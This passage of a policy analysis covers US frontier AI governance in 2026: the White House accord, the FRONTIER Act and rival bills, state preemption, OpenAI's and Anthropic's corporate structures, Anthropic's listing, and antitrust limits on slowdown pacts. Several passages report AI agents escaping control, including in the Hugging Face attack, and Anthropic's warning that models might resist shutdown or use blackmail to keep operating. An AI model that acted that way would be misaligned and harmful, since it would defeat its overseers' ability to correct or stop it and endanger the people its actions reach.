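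The administration has a framework for reviewing frontier models but had not published it by September, when a group of organizations asked it to. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs the framework to write its own rules. Until the administration publishes it, outsiders can't tell what the reviewers look for or whether they treat companies alike.

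Making the tests compulsory would not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with releases.

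The government can also set conditions, such as an outside audit, for the AI it buys. These conditions bind only companies that want the contract, and officials can use them to weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them. In February 2026 the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

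Emergency powers are broader but fit AI poorly. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information from companies and make them put government orders ahead of other work. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers threats largely from abroad, and export controls can stop foreigners from getting a technology. Congress did not write any of these laws to stop an American company from running a dangerous model at home.

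The federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An administration can evidently halt a model without a statute designed for the purpose. Such a statute could still define the grounds for a suspension and require a prompt review. Anthropic had particular reason to want those protections, since the same administration had banned it from the Pentagon four months earlier.

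### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, and an executive order that day told agencies to use it. The companies agreed that each frontier developer should have four layers of protection, which Business Standard and Infosecurity Magazine describe:

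- Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. It pays special attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models don't enter other people's systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team. Staff check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
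- An outside auditor or evaluator. Someone independent of the company makes a similar assessment.
- A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The layers are a sensible way to catch mistakes. If an agent escaped a test without setting off an alarm, the internal team might find the faulty alarm, the auditor might notice that the team had missed it, and the directors could insist on a repair. But the accord does not provide for reporting to a regulator or the public, so an auditor could find that the controls had failed without anyone outside the company knowing.

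The accord also sets no deadlines or penalties. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the signatories have no common testing method, so a good result at Google could mean something different from a good result at xAI. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites governance expert Luiza Jarovsky's point that the accord leaves terms such as "alignment" undefined. The companies did promise to meet regularly to work out standards.

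That is almost the only firm promise in the document. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and use "will" only for their meetings. The article is by a former official who negotiated security agreements for the government committee that reviews foreign investment. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

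### Whether the FTC could enforce a broken pledge

If one of the six companies never hired an outside auditor, the FTC would struggle to call this deceptive, because the company said it believed it should have one, not that it did. The agency would also need to show that the pledge was likely to influence customers. A hospital choosing a model for its patient records might well care about the accord, but someone who wants help with a cover letter probably wouldn't.

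The case would be much stronger if the company had advertised that it followed the accord. The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary privacy programs for data sent from Europe. A sales brochure that falsely claimed independent audits would be similar. Companies could avoid the risk by not mentioning the accord, which would make it even harder for outsiders to tell whether they kept their word.

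Earlier pledges give some idea of what to expect. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight of these commitments by checking their public statements and conduct against a detailed list of criteria. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

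A zero means that the public had no evidence that the company had kept its promise to protect its weights. The company may still have protected them, since security teams have good reasons not to publish their methods. The new accord will be harder to score because its commitments are less detailed than those of 2023.

### The bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft bill. In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a third approach (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Their talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall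 out in Senate*, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | Senate negotiators' outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for big spenders | Makers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending | AI developers; details unsettled |
| Main duties | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports, yearly audit | Tests, safety plan, model reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Reasonable precautions against harm |
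| Outside checks | Licensed organizations assess the largest developers | Registered evaluators review each developer | Government auditors could test products |
| Who could halt a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Unsettled; a role for federal courts |
| State law | Bars state rules on the same subjects | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Blocks state rules on certain risks |

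**Coverage.** The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold must report incidents and publish a report with each new model. A developer is "large" if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years and earned more than $50 million in revenue. Large developers must also have a framework and a yearly audit. The top tier starts at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

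Because a company has to pass both the revenue and spending thresholds, a laboratory that spent $5 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would not have to produce a framework, or a model report until it released something. Anthropic's draft would probably cover that laboratory, since the framework behind it counts high revenue *or* high spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which would be a problem if dangerous models became cheap to build.

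Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. California's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, but this bill almost certainly would have. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", though, so companies could still dispute whether smaller incidents count.

Developers in the top tier would hire an independent, federally licensed organization to assess them and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't have it softened after seeing a draft. The company would still choose the organization, which leaves much of the conflict of interest found in the Gujarat experiment. People hurt in a catastrophe could sue the organization only for willful misconduct, not for a careless assessment.

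The organization would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model whose risk had an expected cost of $2 billion a year would pass if its benefits were worth $3 billion, even if the benefits went to its customers and the risk fell on everyone. A limit on the risk would protect bystanders better.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill counts a present or impending danger as imminent and uses California's thresholds for casualties and damage. A provisional order could last 45 days. The company could demand a hearing inside the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order with "adequate evidence". No court could review the order until the secretary made it final, except on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90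 days, and the secretary could renew it. Each violation could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

Anthropic's draft has similar limits on the amount of harm, but only a federal judge in Washington could stop the model. This better protects a company from a vindictive official. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the process needn't be slow. But a judge has no technical staff and would have to choose between the department's experts and the company's. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

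Both texts would bar the rest of the government from halting a model on these grounds, and the FRONTIER Act would bar even the president. A suspension like the one Anthropic faced in June would have to meet the statute's conditions if the government justified it by imminent catastrophic risk.

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. The bill would require a kill switch in every advanced model and let the company decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that doctors might have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A compute threshold would largely answer Paul's objection. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative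 Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### Whether companies are writing their own rules

AI Central calls the accord regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own benefit. The six signatories agreed on measures that the leading laboratories largely have already, and the document suggests turning them into law later. Smaller rivals would then have to pay for auditors and oversight teams that the leaders already employ. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight.

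The reply is that the companies had not asked for any of this. Earlier in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower development and binding rules, including permanent outside evaluators at each company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals could have asked for much less intrusive rules. The federal bills also exempt small firms from their heaviest duties. And officials need advice from people who understand the systems. Lorica (2026) accepts this in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, but doesn't think the laboratories should write the rules.

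A company's motive is a poor guide to whether its proposal is good. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors. The charge of regulatory capture is weak when it concerns barriers to small firms, at least for bills that apply only at $1 billion or more in spending. It is stronger when a company's draft limits what the government can do to that company. Anthropic's proposal would remove every agency's power to halt its models and replace some state rules. A legislature can still use the useful parts if its members know who wrote them.

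### Preemption by Congress and by the president

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme, so Congress can bar states from regulating a subject even if it doesn't replace their rules. In 2025 Republicans tried to do roughly that with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

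Trump then tried to override state AI laws with Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and the president generally can't attach conditions to grants without authorization from Congress. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and the effort had stalled by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). SB 53 and the other frontier laws remained on the books.

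In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override state laws without creating a new regulator (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year bar on state laws about how companies build models. It would have applied even to AB 2013, California's training-data law (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

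The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Its July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on negligence and consumer protection, and could still protect children. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because the bill doesn't deal with them.

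Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revision that would change the clause to "floor preemption". The federal rules would become a minimum, and states could keep or pass stricter ones. Illinois could keep its audits, and California could adopt the shutdown power it is considering. Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

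### What the Constitution already forbids states to do

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and judges infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. The frontier laws treat a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, so a claim of discrimination would be weak. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork law also makes it hard to argue that the burden on interstate trade is excessive.

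A challenge would be more likely to succeed if two states made contradictory demands, for instance if one required a developer to publish details of a hacking test and another prohibited it. The current frontier laws don't conflict in this way.

### One national rule or several state ones

The case for a single federal rule is mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which depends on the group's own assumptions. Most of the 131 laws have little to do with frontier safety. Developers face only three laws on that subject, all built on one template, so complying with them is a much smaller burden.

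A better argument for a national rule is that frontier risks cross state borders. If an escaped agent attacked a power company in Ohio, residents would have no frontier law of their own, and they can't vote for the California legislators whose rules govern the developer. The federal government also has intelligence agencies that can tell better than any state whether a foreign power is trying to steal a model's weights.

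The argument for state experiments goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. He was partly right about AI regulation. California tried mandatory disclosure, New York shortened the reporting deadline and Illinois added audits. The attack on Hugging Face then exposed a gap in all three laws' definition of an incident, which the FRONTIER Act would close. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had much less to learn from. But a state's failure can hurt people elsewhere, since the companies sell the same models everywhere.

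A federal minimum that states could exceed would keep most of the benefits of both federal and state regulation. Every American would get some protection, and a state that saw a new danger could act without waiting for Congress. Companies would still face different state rules, but complying would be easier if every state accepted the same federal forms. Preemption would be hardest to justify if the federal rule were weaker than the state laws it replaced, or if there were no federal rule at all. Anthropic took a similar position in June, writing that without a strong federal law, states "should retain full authority to legislate".

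### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, which will put Trahan in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. Obernolte had hoped for a House vote on AI legislation in December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The change makes broad preemption unlikely. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, most Democrats resist weakening the safeguards in California, Illinois and New York. A federal minimum like Trahan's revision has a better chance in the House, but technology companies have less reason to support it if they must still follow state rules. Senate Democrats would also need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

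Trump is the larger obstacle. In September he said that existing law was enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Bloomberg reported that in November he told foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but its leaders could try to attach AI rules to a defense or spending bill that he wanted to sign.

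Committee chairs don't need the president's signature to hold hearings or issue subpoenas. From January they could demand the administration's framework for reviewing models, question the executives who signed the accord, and ask each company to name its outside auditor and hand over the auditor's reports.

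## Profit, company form and shareholders

A company's legal form could restrain it if the directors had to serve the public as well as the shareholders and someone could sue them for failing to. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted a form meant to work something like this, while Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary corporations.

### What the directors of a public benefit corporation owe

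A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, created its version in 2013. Delaware also requires directors to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The purpose in Anthropic's charter is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

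The law doesn't fix how much weight directors must give each interest. They satisfy it if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Owning the company's shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict. Suppose a board had to choose between releasing a model now and testing it for three more months, which would lose the company $5 billion in sales. A court would probably uphold either choice if the directors had read the test results first.

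The statute lets only shareholders sue over the balance, not the people meant to benefit. Those who sue must together hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, 2% was worth $10 billion. Anthropic has now listed, so about 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83 would be enough.

Such suits are rare mainly because people who buy shares to make money seldom object to high profits. A winning plaintiff would usually get a court order but no money, and judges defer to directors. There are also few listed companies of this kind. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* mentions the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva, all far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

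The form is more useful to directors who want to give up some profit. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. But a company can abandon the form. Musk's xAI, which began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, dropped that status in 2024. In Delaware, holders of a simple majority of the voting shares can drop the status unless the charter requires more.

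### OpenAI's path to its present structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' profits. Microsoft could earn up to 100 times its first investment, and by 2024 it had invested more than $13 billion, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole enterprise.

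That board used its strongest power once, in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Nobody had seriously disputed the board's legal authority to dismiss him, but it could not uphold its decision against the opposition of the employees and the investor the company depended on.

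In late 2024 OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion, which would become debt if the company didn't convert to a more conventional structure. OpenAI then proposed that the nonprofit give up control. It dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* reports.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had leverage over OpenAI because it was a charity. Delaware's represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". California's supervises charities that hold assets in the state. No official has either role at an ordinary company.

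On September 5, 2025, while still reviewing OpenAI's revised restructuring plan, Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware wrote to the company about Adam Raine's death and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote. WTOP reported that they also said OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this.

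In October 2025 they agreed not to object to the restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The Foundation keeps control through a special class of shares. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the conditions:

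- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings but not be a member of that board.
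- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company or in the company's mission. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than the ordinary duty to balance interests. Its weakness is that the directors decide which questions concern safety, and they could treat a launch date as a commercial matter. The committee's power to stop a release also goes beyond anything in the White House accord about board committees. But the memorandum sets no penalties, and an attorney general would get 21 days' warning of a sale but would have to ask a judge to block it.

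### How the attorneys general have used the conditions

OpenAI met at least one condition about six weeks early, when it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026 as the second Foundation director who doesn't also serve on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, points out that the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. If the Foundation's board had to consider removing the company's directors, most of its members would be judging themselves. The same site reports that about two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and two other OpenAI leaders held shares. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies but doesn't forbid such deals.

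It is unclear whether the safety committee has ever stopped a release. When OpenAI called off its GPT-6.1 Astra launch in September 2026, WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) described this as the company's decision. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and would inform the committee. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

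Both attorneys general have investigated OpenAI since the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a cybersecurity inquiry and doesn't mention the 2025 agreement. Bonta's November suit names both the Foundation and the company, but the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and nuisance law. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware also served a subpoena, a year after it approved the restructuring.

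The agreement was probably a poor basis for California's suit. Most of its conditions concern who makes decisions, and OpenAI could have met all of them while its agents escaped. The general laws also let the state ask for money. Delaware, unlike users or hacking victims, could still raise the question of whether the Foundation's directors neglected their duty to the public. But the officials were in the strongest position before October 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to object, and now they have to go to court.

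### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general represents its intended beneficiaries. It relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements that keep them from having a financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a single share that lets them elect directors, but it pays nothing and they cannot sell it.

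The trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the company's founders hold 50.1% of the votes in that election. The trust nominates the seventh but needs the agreement of a board committee that the founders are expected to control, Boston 25 News reports. If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a release and the other three didn't, the seventh would decide, and the founders would have had a say in choosing that person.

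The trustees cannot give orders to management. Anthropic told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would gain control only after enough founders had left.

This arrangement protects the founders from investors who want faster releases. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which may make them less eager for profit. But nobody outside the company can make them be careful. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote them, and *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, concludes that investors must trust the founders to do the right thing. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Anthropic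 warned shareholders they may find it hard to replace directors and managers.

### What Anthropic's stock listing changed

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial offering on record, according to AP's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. OpenAI had decided in September to delay its own listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

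A listed company must publish accounts every quarter and promptly report major events. It also faces two main kinds of investor lawsuit. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued under the prospectus can recover losses if it contained a false or misleading statement of material fact, without proving that the company meant to mislead. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors suing over later statements must use the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money because the truth came out.

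Suppose a company told investors that outsiders test every model before release, but it had skipped the test for one. If the share price fell when a newspaper revealed this, shareholders would have a good claim. Their claim would be much weaker for a statement such as "we take safety seriously", which judges usually consider too vague for an investor to rely on.

Anthropic told investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve its public purpose, the Los Angeles Times reports. It also warned that its models might "resist shutdown" or resort to "blackmail" to keep operating. If models help to build their successors, they could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. After these warnings, an investor could hardly claim to have been misled about the danger. By describing the risk, the company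 has met its duty under securities law, which doesn't require it to reduce the risk.

Boeing's case shows that this kind of law benefits investors. In 2022 the company paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that, after the first 737 MAX crash, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. The commission set the money aside for investors. The families of the 346 people who died in the two crashes had to seek compensation under other laws.

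Some dangers also have too small an expected effect on a company's value to matter to investors. Suppose tests reveal a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would do $20 trillion of harm to other people and destroy a company worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. The expected loss is $175 million to shareholders, or about one cent a share, and $2 billion to everyone else. An investor could reasonably ignore a cent a share, so the company might not have to disclose the test result.

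Listing still helps the public somewhat. Anyone can read a prospectus, and an injured person could cite it to show that the company foresaw the danger. Gadinis expects listed AI companies to reveal much more because investors will keep asking questions.

### Whether competition weakens safety promises

A company that delays a model bears the cost, while most of the safety benefit goes to other people. If its rivals keep going, it may also lose customers without making the world much safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly describe their position this way, and that more than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, told WBOI that the companies are "locked in a race" and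 that it is unclear whether the public can trust them when a competitor is close behind.

Companies have cited their rivals when they changed their promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced this with a version that dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. It also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and it promised regular public reports on risk.

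OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Two other changes are harder to interpret. The Conversation noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in a tax filing released in November 2025. But the legally important wording is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the October agreement left in place. In September 2026, Altman matched a pledge by Anthropic to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which will place a team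 of six inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but argues that its access falls short of Altman's pledge. A first phase might lead to more access, so it is too early to say that OpenAI broke the pledge.

These changes show that competition affects what companies promise, but not that it has made their models less safe, since a company can weaken a written commitment and still do the tests. But an outsider can hold a company only to what it has promised, and California's SB 53 lets large developers promise less if they publish their reasons.

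### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development until safety research catches up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that Amodei wanted enough time to test and safeguard models before companies release them or use them to train successors, not a halt. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his proposal within hours.

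Each company is free to slow development on its own, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to delay products looks much like an agreement to limit output. Safety is a weak defense under this law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it led to dangerous buildings, and refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful. Judges also have reason to be wary of industries that slow down together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

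Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google within about a week of the essay. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Those statements may not prove an agreement, because executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to act on it. But plaintiffs who win antitrust cases collect three times their losses, so even a doubtful suit can discourage companies from cooperating.

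Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express). OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

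Officials of both parties have taken OpenAI's side on that point. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. A 2014 government statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, but it doesn't cover agreements on the pace of development, such as a promise not to train a larger model before June. An existing statute on joint research gives only partial protection.

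A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan before carrying it out, but private plaintiffs can still sue even if the department doesn't object. A law is the safest route, because companies may lobby together for a limit on development and would break no antitrust rule by obeying one set by Congress. Legislators would then decide on the pace, which also answers the objection of Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, to a few aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

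### Whether profit also rewards safety

The opposing view is that customers pay for models they can trust. A bank won't keep an agent that deletes its records, and Anthropic's largest customers spend enough to insist on reliable models. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told Boston 25 News that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models used to answer almost any question, however dangerous, and have become much more cautious. The companies were competing hard for revenue during that change. Kreps also wonders whether competition from less restricted Chinese models will make them less cautious again.

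OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face attack offers some support too. Holland & Knight reports that the company paused part of its training and slowed other development. It later delayed Astra when rivals were ready to take its customers. OpenAI was under investigation and heavy press coverage at the time, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the market.

Research on airlines suggests that financial health matters more for safety than the profit motive. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) found that less profitable US airlines tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones. If AI companies behave similarly, OpenAI's heavy losses are a greater worry than Anthropic's new shareholders.

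Reputation disciplines companies best when customers can see a failure and know whom to blame. Boeing lost more than $20 billion over the 737 MAX, but only after crashes had killed people. In AI, blame also spreads to other companies. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a careless company suffers only part of the damage from its own mistakes. Customers may never hear of some mistakes, since even the victims of a break-in don't always notice it.
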